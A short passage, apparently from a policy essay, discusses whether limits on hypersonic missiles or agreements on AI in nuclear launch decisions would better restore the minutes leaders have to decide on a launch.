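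His remedies differ, however. He would prioritize limits on hypersonic missiles, which maneuver around sensors and defenses, over agreements about AI in launch decisions. He says these missiles can cut decision time to single-digit minutes. Missiles fired from nearby submarines can already do that, so restricting hypersonic weapons alone would not restore the lost time. But anything that gave leaders more time could help at several steps. Officers could compare more data before calling the president, and the president could ask more questions before answering. The extra minutes would be useful whether a person or software made the assessment, provided that neither side used them to prepare a faster launch.
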